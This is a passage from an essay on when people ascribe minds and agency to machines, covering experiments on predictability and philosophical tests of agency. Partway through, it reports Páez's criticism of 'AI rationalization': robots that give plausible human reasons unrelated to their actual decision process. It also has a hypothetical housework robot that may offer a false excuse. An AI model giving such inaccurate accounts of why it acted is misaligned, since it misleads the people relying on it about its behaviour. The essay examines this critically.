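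The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but both averages are close to the bottom of the scale, so participants mostly denied that the gadgets had minds. The descriptions also differed in more than predictability. In the predictable version, the owner programs Clocky and so makes the choice herself, while in the unpredictable version Clocky seems to choose on its own. Participants expected to have less control over the unpredictable gadgets, but nobody asked them how well they could predict either kind.

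Participants might simply have associated unpredictability with humans. To check, the researchers asked 39 other people which was more typical of a human, predictable movement or movement "that could occur in one of two ways at random". Twenty-four chose predictable movement. This doesn't fit well with the everyday idea that people are unpredictable and machines are predictable, at least if "unpredictable" means random.

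In another experiment, 55 visitors to a science museum in Chicago asked a robot called Asimo ten yes-or-no questions through a computer. Asimo's answers came in a random order unrelated to the questions. The visitors then rated the robot on scales from 1 to 5.

| Asimo's answers | How predictable it seemed | How much mind it seemed to have |
|---|---|---|
| 8 yes, 2 no | 2.88 | 1.57 |
| 2 yes, 8 no | 3.79 | 1.26 |
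| 5 yes, 5 no | 2.42 | 1.87 |

Asimo received the highest ratings for mind when its answers were evenly split between "yes" and "no", though only the difference from the mostly "no" version was reliable. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right eight times out of ten with either the mostly "yes" or the mostly "no" version. Yet visitors found the mostly "no" version clearly more predictable, perhaps because "no" was more often the correct answer to their questions. The ratings of mind followed this perceived predictability rather than Asimo's actual predictability.

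The theory also implies that people who have more reason to predict a robot should ascribe more mental characteristics to it, even if the robot does nothing different. Sixty-three people watched six clips of a robot called R1, each of which stopped before the action finished. In one clip a person hit R1, and on-screen text gave two possible endings, in which R1 would either strike back or retract. Some participants had to predict what would happen and earned a dollar for each correct prediction, while the others only watched. Before anyone saw the endings, those who made predictions gave R1 an average of 2.20 out of 7 for mental characteristics, compared with 1.65 from the others. This difference is harder to explain by an association between unpredictability and people, because both groups saw the same clips. But the paid group also rated R1 somewhat higher on other traits, such as efficiency,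 and the analysis did not show that the increase was specific to mental characteristics. The paid participants may have been watching the robot more closely or feeling more generous towards it.

### Randomness and human timing

People may make a similar inference about themselves. In *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will*, Ebert and Wegner (2011) found that participants who had to perform a random sequence of actions felt freer than those who performed a fixed one. In a second experiment, people judged animated figures freer when the figures moved at random, even if most of the randomness came from the figures' surroundings. This is the same mistake as attributing an ant's winding path to the ant when the shape of the beach causes it.

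The experiment on people's own actions is harder to interpret. Someone who follows a fixed sequence has no choice at any step, while someone told to be random has to pick each action herself. She could be right that she had more freedom, but she might have felt free because she was making choices, not because her actions were random.

Too much randomness could also make a robot seem less human. When a person presses a button each time a light comes on, their response times vary slightly, usually with many quick responses and a few slow ones. A robot that always took exactly 400 milliseconds would seem mechanical, but one that took anything from a tenth of a second to a minute would probably seem broken.

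Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022), in *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*, tested this kind of variation with the humanoid robot iCub in a nonverbal version of Turing's imitation game, which originally used written conversation. People watched iCub press buttons in a game and judged whether a person or a program controlled it. The game involved matching shapes and colours, according to Popular Science's *How an AI managed to confuse humans in an imitation game*. The program's reaction times stayed within the human range but were not distributed like a person's. Observers recognised the person more often than chance, but they could not tell when the program was in control.

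These two results are compatible. Suppose observers answer "a person" 60 per cent of the time when a person is in control and 50 per cent of the time when the program is. They recognise the person more often than chance, but across an equal number of both cases they are right only 55 per cent of the time, which is slightly better than guessing.

Observers in an earlier nonverbal test did better. *Autistic traits and sensitivity to human-like features of robot behavior* (2015) reports that people could detect human-like behaviour from very subtle cues without knowing what the difference was, and that people with fewer autistic traits were more sensitive to it. So the iCub result may depend on the task. In IO+'s *Response time variability in robots can be perceived as human-like*, the team says the robot passed "in this specific task" and hopes to try more complex behaviour next.

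### Moving in and out of time

A robot might also seem more human because it moves in time with a person. *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* (Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel, 2019) compares two opposing predictions. According to the feature-overlap hypothesis, people who move in time with a robot see it as more like themselves, and so ascribe more human characteristics to it. According to the autonomy hypothesis, a robot that moves out of time is less predictable and seems to act on its own, so people should ascribe more human characteristics to it than to a synchronized robot.

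The researchers analysed data from 53 people, who each spent two sessions with QBo, a small robot with a round head and no limbs. In one session the person and the robot moved their heads in time with each other, and in the other they moved out of time. Twenty-seven participants led the movements and 26 followed the robot. Everyone then did three things:

- They shared a reaction task with QBo, in which people respond faster when a signal appears on their own side of the screen. The researchers took the size of this advantage as a sign of how much a person was taking the robot into account.
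- They decided how much of a sum of money to give to QBo.
- They filled in questionnaires about its mental characteristics.

Timing had no reliable effect on the advantage in the reaction task, the money offered or the questionnaire scores. Participants who led the movements offered QBo 33 per cent of the money after moving in time with it and 29 per cent after moving out of time. On one questionnaire, where the lowest possible score was 5, they gave it 8.07 and 8.81 respectively.

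The study is a weaker test of the autonomy hypothesis than it seems, because only the participants who led met a robot that was predictable in one session and unpredictable in the other. When the robot led, it moved at random in both sessions, and only the person's instructions changed. The participants who led gave slightly higher questionnaire scores after the unpredictable session, as the autonomy hypothesis implies, but the differences were too small to rely on. Heijnen and colleagues also compared how well the data fitted models with and without an effect of timing. The questionnaire data favoured the model without the effect by less than 2 to 1, so a small effect remains quite possible. The money data favoured the same model by about 4 to 1.

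### Surprises that change people's minds

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory holds that people readily ascribe human characteristics to things, then take some of them back on reflection. Baker, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, raise a more basic challenge by describing evidence that people sometimes withhold these characteristics at first and ascribe them on reflection.

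In one set of experiments, Daniel Levin and colleagues told people that a robot had chosen one of two objects on a table. The objects then changed places, and people had to predict the robot's next choice. Anyone who thinks the robot wants the object should predict that it will choose the same object in its new place. Participants distinguished sharply between humans, who they thought would pursue the object, and robots and computers. They ascribed more goals to the robot only after closely watching it make a series of goal-directed choices. They presumably saw a goal because the choices formed a pattern, not because the choices were surprising.

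Baker and colleagues also asked 122 people to write a few sentences for or against believing in God, and then showed them a short video of a robot whose intentions were unclear. People who reported more conflict or doubt in their thinking ascribed more mind to the robot. But in an earlier study, where people worked in a simulated emergency with a robot that could not perceive its surroundings, those with more conflict in their thinking ascribed less intention to computers. Surprise may make people reconsider whichever view they started with. For example, a robot's owner may begin to think it has a mind if it unexpectedly fetches an umbrella before she goes out, but may stop thinking so if it repeatedly walks into a glass door.

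### How talk of goals makes things seem predictable

In their last experiment, Waytz and colleagues tested whether anthropomorphism gives people the sense of prediction and control that is supposed to motivate it. Forty-two people watched videos of a puppy, a robot with facial expressions, Clocky and some moving shapes. Each person had to write about two of them as if they had human mental states, and about the other two as objectively as a behaviourist would. People felt better able to understand and predict the two they had anthropomorphised, by about a quarter of the usual spread in ratings.

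This looks like a paradox. Unpredictability leads people to ascribe goals to a thing, but once they have done so it seems less unpredictable, which should weaken their reason for ascribing goals. The researchers compare anthropomorphism to eating, which hunger prompts and which then relieves hunger. A small invented model shows that the two effects can settle into a balance. Let U be how unpredictable a thing seems and M how much mind someone ascribes to it:

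M = t + 0.5U and U = s − 0.5M.

Here t is the person's general tendency to anthropomorphise, and s is how unpredictable the thing would seem if she ascribed no mind to it.

| Case | t | s | Mind ascribed (M) | Unpredictability that remains (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 4 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| A more surprising thing | 1 | 6 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| A person more inclined to anthropomorphise | 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

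People ascribe more mind to things that seem less predictable, as they did with the gadgets. But among people judging the same thing, those who ascribe the most mind to it find it the most predictable.

A study of beliefs about the coronavirus pandemic fits the second pattern. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* (Roberts, Handley and Polito, 2024) surveyed 289 people in Britain on how readily they ascribe minds to things such as trees and computers, and asked them to estimate how many cases and deaths there might be. People who anthropomorphised more were less uncertain about the pandemic. The study can't show whether one caused the other.

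In both studies people *felt* more able to predict something, but neither study tested whether they could. If Clocky chooses at random, an owner who thinks it wants to get her out of bed can predict that it will run away or jump on her, but not which. The volunteers who read GPT-4's explanations of its answers also became much more confident in their forecasts, but not clearly more accurate. Ascribing a goal to a machine can also improve the forecasts themselves, as it did for people who played against Dennett's chess computer, but only if the goal is right and the machine pursues it fairly competently.

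### A manner of speaking

People who say that a shopping trolley has a mind of its own usually mean that it won't go where they push it. If participants used the phrase in this way, they were only reporting that a gadget was hard to control, which the researchers had just told them. Asking people to answer literally may not prevent this, because the idiom fits the case so well. In *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, Páez reports a more general criticism of such questionnaires: people may work out answers from the questions instead of reporting what they already thought.

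Waytz and colleagues tried to answer this objection with brain scans. Twenty-three people memorised which gadgets were predictable, then, in a scanner, rated how much each had a mind of its own. On a five-point scale, the unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.73 and the predictable ones 1.58. When rating the unpredictable gadgets, participants also showed more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is often active when people think about other minds. The scans showed no such increase in regions that earlier studies had linked to unpredictability or to the movement of living things.

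The scans make it less likely that participants were thinking only about predictability, but the same region is involved in processing rewards and prediction errors. Even if participants were thinking about minds, they may not have believed the gadgets had them. Researchers have found brain activity connected with understanding minds in people reading stories, and readers can follow a character's motives without believing she exists. Four of the 23 participants gave every gadget the lowest possible rating. The scanner experiment also asked only whether the gadgets had "a mind of their own", so the idiom could affect its ratings more than those in the first gadget experiment.

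Levin's task with the two objects avoids some of these difficulties because people have to use an ascribed goal to make a prediction. But none of these methods can show whether a robot *has* a mind. Cucciniello, Sangiovanni and colleagues (2023), in *Mind Perception in HRI*, showed people videos of the same robot, Pepper, giving instructions in different styles. In one comparison, 33 of 43 people chose the authoritarian Pepper over the neutral one as better reflecting a capacity for consciousness. The authoritarian version had red eyes instead of white, looked steadily at the user, and used different speech and gestures. Participants had to pick one of the two, so they could not answer that neither was conscious. Their choices show how people respond to Pepper's manner, but they are not good evidence that red eyes and a steady gaze made the robot more conscious.

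Appearance also affects how people judge robots, but not in proportion to how human the robot looks. Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese (2016), in *Seeing Minds in Others*, asked 160 people to rate faces that changed gradually from a mechanical robot to a humanoid robot and then to a human. Ratings of mind hardly changed between the two robots and rose only once the pictures included human features. A designer could therefore change what people ascribe to a robot by changing its face and not its program.

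### Easy to read, hard to explain

Designers sometimes encourage people to see robots as having beliefs and intentions, hoping this will make the robots easier to understand and trust. Páez doubts that researchers have shown either that people really attribute such mental states to robots or that doing so increases trust. He worries more that making robots easy to understand in this way may obscure what actually drives their decisions.

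Páez gives the example of "AI rationalization", a method that Upol Ehsan and colleagues described in 2018. Their system explains what a machine did by producing the reason a person might give for doing the same thing. The designers do not claim that this reason matches the machine's decision process. They accept the loss of accuracy in return for quick explanations that ordinary users find satisfying. Páez calls the results "lying robots". A robot might tell a patient that it stopped because it was worried about her, when a reflection on the floor had caused a sensor error. She would then wrongly expect it not to stop there when she was away.

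This is also a problem for Stokhof's suggestion that a surprising act should make sense to others afterwards. A robot that could offer enough human reasons could make almost anything it did seem to make sense. The test should therefore be whether the reason given played a part in what the robot did. People would often fail this stricter test too, like the shoppers who could not say why they preferred the stockings on the right.

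Páez thinks a robot can be readable without being opaque, and that how much opacity people should tolerate depends on the robot's purpose and the harm it could do. Someone who plays a game against a robot may enjoy believing that it is out to get her, and loses little if she is wrong. But when a robot looks after vulnerable patients, those responsible for it need to know why it acts as it does, even if the patients prefer a friendlier explanation. Páez suggests displaying the robot's internal states and decisions on a screen, and expects that this would make it harder for viewers to think of the robot as having a human-like mind.

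## The thermostat, the chess computer and the household robot

People can be wrong to ascribe a mind to a gadget that surprises them. But ascribing goals and beliefs to a system is sometimes the best way to predict or explain what it does. Several philosophers count a system as an agent when this is the case, whether or not its behaviour surprises anyone.

Dennett started this approach by using the name "intentional system" for anything we can predict well from the intentional stance, which means treating it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires. Suppose a friend promises on Tuesday to meet your train at 12.40 on Saturday. You can predict where she will be standing four days later, to within a few metres, although you know nothing about the state of her nerves or muscles. A physicist with a perfect scan of her body would find this much harder. Under Dennett's test, she is an intentional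 system because you can predict her well from her beliefs and desires, which almost reverses the everyday idea that machines are predictable and agents are not.

It also doesn't matter whether we can see how a system works inside. Dennett's test, as the philosopher Stephen Stich sums it up in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), is whether we can usefully predict an object by assuming that it will behave rationally. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett applied the test to any system that we can predict and explain this way, "whatever its innards". Good chess computers pass, according to *The Intentional Stance*, a page of Lancaster University course notes. Dennett later went further and held that anything we can predict reliably and in detail this way is a believer in the fullest sense.

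### What the thermostat wants

This test may count too many things as agents. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, describes a thermostat that closes its switch at noon. We could say that it perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch would achieve this. These ascriptions predict the switch's behavior very well. But a lavatory cistern would also pass the test, because we could say that it wants to be full and notices when it isn't. If all such devices are agents, the word no longer distinguishes people from simple mechanisms.

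Bennett's remedy is a "unity condition", under which talk of goals must group together things that a description of the mechanism would leave separate. An animal looks for food in many ways, set off by different sights and smells. Someone who studied only its physiology would probably find nothing common to these episodes that distinguishes them from the rest of its behaviour. But each time the thermostat closes the switch, a strip of metal has cooled and bent, so a description of the mechanism already covers what the occasions have in common.

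The condition also affects what we can predict. If the boiler fails, the thermostat will keep its switch closed and do nothing else, whereas a woman who wants to be warm may put on a jumper, light a fire or visit a neighbour. Anyone who knows what she wants can predict that she will accept a blanket, even if nobody has offered her one before.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) advises against ignoring thermostats, even if the sceptics are right that they lack some important property. The paper belongs to a programme of research on "as-if" agency, which aims to state mathematically what it means to treat a system as an agent. Its advice is sensible for a mathematician, who can check a definition most easily on a simple case, but it doesn't make the thermostat an agent in any fuller sense.

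### Evidence of agency

Dennett's test also doesn't explain why the predictions succeed. *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, raises this problem. If we can predict a system's behaviour from its supposed goals in the cases we have observed, we still need a reason to expect this to work in very different ones. A user who supposed that each of the three mail filters with the two adjustable numbers "wanted" to catch junk would have predicted them all perfectly on the old messages. She would then have been wrong about the one that threw away a midnight message from the programmer's daughter.

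The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, uses Dennett's method but treats the success of intentional explanations as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. He compares this success to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but is not itself the ability. If your friend really has a belief about the train and a wish to meet you, and these affect where she goes, it is no accident that your prediction works, and it should keep working as long as she has that belief and wish.

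List's main subject is free will, which he thinks requires three things:

- *Intentional agency*: the system can act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: there are different courses of action that it could take.
- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

Only the first of these is a condition for being an agent, though List argues that explaining something as an agent commits us to the second as well. Neither of them is unpredictability. List gives the example of his own behaviour in restaurants, where he always orders something non-alcoholic because he dislikes alcoholic drinks. Friends who know this can predict his order, but he could still order wine, and what he drinks is up to him. Scriven's contrary diner is hard to predict because she values defying the forecaster. List has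 no such wish, but that is no reason to think that only she chooses.

List says something similar about Martin Luther, who reportedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to withdraw his criticism of the Church. Dennett took this as a free choice by someone who could not have done otherwise. List thinks Luther could have done otherwise, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. On either reading, people who knew Luther well might have predicted his refusal, and it would still have been his own choice.

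Causal control means that an agent's intention makes the difference to its action. When List raises his arm to vote yes in a committee, his intention makes the difference if he would not have raised his arm without it, and would still have raised it with the same intention in other similar circumstances. The exact state of every cell in his brain fails this test, because if one cell had been slightly different, he would still have intended to vote yes and his arm would still have gone up. So the intention explains the vote better than the exact brain state does, although the brain state carries the intention.

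### Options at one level and not another

A computer that runs a deterministic program seems to have no alternative possibilities, because its present state fixes its next one. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. Many different circuit states may go with the same beliefs and goals, and they may lead to different actions. So even if the exact state of every circuit allows only one next state, more than one action may be possible given only the computer's beliefs and goals.

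The generator that multiplied by 21 and added 17 is a small model of this. Its hidden number always fixed the next one, but different digits could follow a displayed 6. The process was deterministic in terms of hidden numbers and indeterministic in terms of displayed digits. Even someone who knew the hidden number would have to agree that the digit 6 alone does not settle the next digit, so the indeterminism was not just a matter of ignorance.

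However, the generator also shows that higher-level possibilities are not enough for choice. List therefore counts them as options only if the best explanation of the system treats it as an agent choosing among them. An economist who explains why a shopper bought tea, for example, assumes that she could have bought coffee. One could object that such an explanation doesn't require the alternative to be available. If the restaurant had secretly run out of wine, List's dislike of alcohol would explain his glass of water just as well, although he could not have drunk wine. He could answer that he was still able to *order* wine, and that we are explaining his order. This answer works here, but it depends on correctly describing the action as ordering rather than drinking.

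### The chess computer and the limits of the observer

List says that we should ascribe free will to something only if viewing it as a choosing agent explains it clearly better than not doing so. His account still seems to imply that a simple chess program has free will, since the program considers the possible moves and picks the one that scores best by some measure. List rejects this conclusion because we could equally describe the computer as a device with a fixed rule that takes it from each position on the board to the next. The same goes for the thermostat. With human beings, we often can't do without explanations that treat them as choosing agents. List adds that the same could be true of an AI system so complex that other explanations are "practically infeasible".

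This last step makes the answer depend on the observer's limits again, which the account was supposed to avoid. Suppose that engineers can explain a household assistant only in terms of its beliefs and goals, until somebody invents a tool that lets them follow its circuits easily. On a simple reading of List's rule, the assistant would then lose its free will, although nothing in it had changed. The Enigma machine would have changed its nature in much the same way when the codebreakers at Bletchley Park broke its cipher.

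The chess computer makes the problem worse. Chess has more than 10^40 possible positions, so nobody can write out List's fixed rule as a table. The practical way to state the rule is to give the program, which compares moves by how well they serve its aim. List allows in a footnote that a rule which refers back to the aim may not eliminate choice. Even the designers of Dennett's chess computers could not predict their moves from the design. If the test is which explanations people can use in practice, the chess computer has a good claim to pass.

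List can answer the point about the new tool with his comparison to the driving licence. If intentional explanations are only evidence of agency, the tool changes the evidence but not the assistant. This is a good reply, but it requires an account of what agency is. For List, the system must have some states that represent how things are and others that represent how things are to be, and these must guide what it does. Complexity is poor evidence of such states, since storms are complex but lack them.

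List's idea of causal control gives a better test of agency than how hard it is in practice to explain the behavior in other ways. Suppose neuroscientists could predict List's drink from his brain cells alone. His dislike of alcohol would still make the difference, because he would order the same drink with many slightly different brain states, and would probably order something else if his tastes changed. List himself says that a correct description of the algorithm does not make a description in terms of agency incorrect. He should apply this to the chess computer too, and ask whether anything in it represents its aim and guides its moves. If something does, the computer might count as a very limited agent, which List could accept, since he thinks that agency and free will come in degrees.

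Whether a language model has such states is a question for research. List cites the objection that a model may only be producing likely words and may give inconsistent answers to different users. He also cites Levinstein and Herrmann's reply that accurate beliefs could help a model predict words, so training might produce such beliefs.

### A calculation for devices and agents

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison of explanations into a calculation. A *device* hypothesis describes how a system responds to its inputs. An *agent* hypothesis describes a goal, and assumes that the system usually does what best serves it. The observer starts by giving the two kinds of hypothesis equal chances and then watches what the system does. By Bayes' rule,

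P(agent | behaviour) = M_g ÷ (M_d + M_g).

M_d is the probability of the observed behaviour under the device hypotheses taken together, and M_g is its probability under the agent hypotheses.

A hypothetical robot is near the middle of a large, empty room divided into squares, with a balloon in each corner. At each step it moves one square up, down, left or right. For this room, the formulas reduce to two rules.

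- *Device*: the robot's response depends on the direction of its last move. The chance of a particular response is (the number of times it has already responded in that way to that direction + 1) ÷ (the number of times it has faced that direction + 4).
- *Agent*: for any one balloon, two of the four moves bring the robot closer, and these are its best moves. The chance that it makes one of them is (best moves so far + 1) ÷ (moves so far + 2), shared equally between the two. The observer then averages the results for the four balloons.

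Suppose one robot goes round in a small square twice. It meets each of four directions twice and responds in the same way both times. The device hypothesis gives this a probability of

(1/4 × 2/5)^4 = 1/10,000.

For every balloon, half its moves are best moves and half are not, which gives an agent score of 1/161,280.

A second robot zigzags towards the top right-hand corner. All eight of its moves are best moves for that balloon, so the score for that goal is

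(1/2)^8 × (1/2 × 2/3 × … × 8/9) = 1/256 × 1/9 = 1/2,304.

| The robot's eight moves | Device score | Agent score, averaged over the balloons | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| up, right, down, left, up, right, down, left | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 161,280 | 6% |
| up, up, right, up, right, right, up, right | 1 in 33,600 | about 1 in 4,540 | 88% |

In the second result, almost half of the agent score comes from the balloon at the bottom left, even though the robot never approached it. The rule allows for agents of any competence, including one that always makes the wrong move, so running steadily away from a balloon counts as much as running towards it. One might defend this by saying that avoiding something is also a goal.

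Orseau and colleagues tested longer paths in a room with walls. A robot that ran in circles for 25 steps counted as a device, and so did one that turned whenever it met a wall. A robot that went straight to a balloon counted as an agent, and so did one that took 66 steps to reach a balloon when 36 would have been enough. A robot that switched to a different balloon partway counted as an agent only when the calculation allowed for changes of goal.

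When a robot chose every move at random for 100 steps, the probability that it was a device came out at 0.92. Neither the device hypotheses nor the agent hypotheses explained its path well, and a forecaster who gave each direction a one-in-four chance would have done slightly better than both. Unpredictability is not a sign of agency in this calculation, which compares how well goals and reactions predict the behaviour.

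A reactive system can still count as an agent. Orseau and colleagues mention that one part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, chooses a move from the position alone, without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this part would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. They consider the thermostat a borderline case because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

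These verdicts depend on the observer's assumptions. The wall-follower might have scored better as an agent if the possible goals had included keeping away from walls, but the observer considered only the four balloons. In the most general version of the theory, the device hypotheses include every possible program, with longer programs given less weight. One of these programs could contain a planner and a goal. If the planner takes L bits to write, the odds in favour of agency cannot exceed 2^L to 1, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising device hypotheses for their computing time. But the agent hypotheses would not be penalised for the time spent planning, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, the researchers propose an extra penalty on goals. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective.

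*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further, arguing that people can in general interpret a system as an agent in many different ways, or not as an agent at all. It therefore doubts that anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents by their behaviour, even in principle. If so, List's appeal to what is going on inside a system matters more, because two systems that behave the same way may be guided by different internal states.

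### Why the robot left the dishes

Dennett, List and Orseau and colleagues all ask whether an observer does better by ascribing goals. Hooker asks whether the system has reasons that it could give. He defines an action as behaviour that can be explained both mechanically, in terms of biology or circuits, and as the result of reasons the agent had for it. A mosquito's bite has only a mechanical explanation, since nobody can reasonably suppose that the mosquito thought about feeding. A hiccup isn't an action either, but holding your breath to stop the hiccups is, even if it doesn't work, because you could explain why you tried it.

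Hooker imagines a robot that does housework. Its owner knows its program thoroughly and could work out everything it will do, given enough time and computing power. One day the robot neglects the dishes, and she asks why. It replies that its joints are starting to rust and that washing up would make the rust worse. When she asks how it knows, it says that its mechanic found the rust at a check-up and told it to avoid water until it had a protective coating. Hooker thinks that if she can routinely talk to it like this, she can reasonably regard it as an agent, even if its mechanism is simple enough for her to follow.

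Hooker does require some transparency, because people must be able to tell whether the robot has reasons and what they are. The transparency need not be complete, since other people are often inscrutable and we spend our lives learning to guess their motives. His requirement is almost the opposite of the everyday one, that an agent be unpredictable. A robot that nobody could understand at all would be a worse candidate for agency than one whose owner could follow its thinking.

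But a robot of the kind Páez calls a liar might give the same fluent answer about rust when it had really skipped the dishes because of a faulty timer. The owner can check by having the mechanic apply the coating. If the robot then goes back to the sink, the rust probably made the difference. If it still refuses, or if it also stops dusting, she should doubt its story. She is in effect testing for what List calls causal control.

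In a 2019 version of the argument, written with Tae Wan Kim, Hooker also insists on the true reason. A designer might give a self-driving ambulance hundreds of separate instructions to use its siren without an emergency, one for each pair of places and each hour of the day, but the real reason behind all of them is to get there faster. Hooker and Kim add that the robot would also have to produce reasons that somebody could examine, and that the output of its neural network is a cause of its behaviour, not a reason for it. This last claim seems too quick as a general rule, because the activity of a person's nerve cells is also a cause, but some of it presumably carries her reasons. The same could be true of some of the activity inside a network.

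Hooker also concludes that unethical behaviour is not action at all. He thinks that reasons explain behaviour only if they are coherent, and that unethical reasons never are. Someone who lies merely because it is convenient is committed to everyone lying when it is convenient, but then nobody would believe the lie, and it would fail. On this view, a con artist who spends months planning a fraud is not acting when he carries it out, though most people would say that he acted deliberately. The idea of two explanations does not depend on this view, because we can explain the fraud by the con artist's reasons without approving of them or wanting everyone to share them.

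The owner might also say that she is only playing along, and that the robot is just a cleverly programmed machine. Hooker replies that if she chooses to deal with it as an agent, and can reasonably explain its behavior by its reasons, then to be consistent she must regard it as an agent. He is less sure that she must choose to deal with it that way.

### Changing the level, changing the verdict

Other philosophers don't require an agent to have beliefs or reasons. Floridi and Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), use three criteria. An agent is *interactive* if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state. It is *autonomous* if it can also change its state without a stimulus, and *adaptable* if it can change the rules by which its state changes. They argue that something can meet these criteria, and can even be a moral agent, without free will or mental states. But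 whether it meets them depends on the level of description, or "level of abstraction", that somebody chooses.

Whether a learning thermostat counts as adaptable depends on this choice. Its target for seven in the morning starts at 18 degrees. Whenever the owner turns the dial to a different temperature, the thermostat moves its target halfway there. If she turns it to 22 on two mornings, the target rises to 20 and then to 21. It also has a clock, so it switches the heating on by itself. To the owner, the thermostat is interactive because it responds to the dial, autonomous because it switches the heating on by itself, and adaptable because its rule has changed from heating the house to 18 degrees to heating it to 21. The engineer sees that only a stored number has changed and that the rule, "move the target halfway", has stayed the same, so to her the thermostat is not adaptable.

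The same trick works on any machine that changes its rules in a regular way, because we can always treat the changing rules as part of the machine's state and add a fixed rule for how they change. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, distinguish the user's view from the designer's for a related reason. They argue that if the table that controls an artificial agent cannot be modified, we can see from the designer's view how the agent differs from a human being. Such an agent is, in their view, not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They think the designer keeps a strong responsibility even for an agent that can modify its whole table and learn.

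*Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012) objects that there are no natural levels of abstraction. If that is right, neither the owner nor the engineer has the correct view, and whether the thermostat is an agent depends on who is asking. Floridi and Sanders accept that agency depends on the level, but this makes their criteria a weak guide to what the thermostat is. List also relies on levels, but his version has some advantage because he gives a reason to prefer one of them, which is that it contains the differences that matter to the system's behaviour.

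### Goals of one's own

Many people will feel that these accounts leave out something that real intentions require. According to *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, by the philosopher Maud van Lier and the physicist Gorka Muñoz-Gil, things must be "up to" an agent. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but people have prescribed whether and how the Mars rover explores, so neither is up to the rover. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, does astonishing things by itself, but it did not decide to take on that task either.

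But Hooker argues that engineers can give a machine its goals and personality without making it less autonomous, since nature and society give us ours. A nurse who follows a doctor's instructions didn't choose the treatment, but she is still acting when she gives the injection. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require an agent's behaviour to reflect what it has experienced and learned as an individual, but they don't require it to invent its goals from nothing. Their requirement excludes single-celled organisms, which they think respond as their kind does, whereas Jaeger counts even a bacterium as an agent. It doesn't permanently exclude machines, because a robot could in time have its own history of experience and learning.

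List considers a similar worry about initiative. The philosopher Sven Nyholm has argued that robots don't act on their own, and that we should see people as starting and supervising what people and robots do together. List replies that a system that waits for instructions may still make choices while carrying them out, and he compares it when inactive to a hibernating animal. He also imagines a drone that guards a coastline for a long time and has to deal with threats nobody defined in advance. Such a drone would take some initiatives, although people gave it the task.

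A harder objection is that a system has no real desires unless there is something it is like to have them, and that a thermostat doesn't mind if the house is cold. List treats consciousness as a separate question. He defines agency and free will by what an outside observer could in principle describe, and consciousness by what a subject experiences. Companies give his view some support, because economists explain what a firm does by its aims and its view of the market, and few of them suppose that the firm itself feels anything. But a firm consists of conscious people, so a critic can say that its aims come from them.

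The critic may also point out that people can act without much feeling, as when they sign a routine form, only because they care about something else, such as being paid. List's definition doesn't refute this, because he chose to leave consciousness out of it. He mentions the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. Dennett denied that the idea makes sense. If it does, a zombie friend would be on the platform at 12.40 just as a conscious one would. List would say that she had chosen to come, and the critic would disagree.
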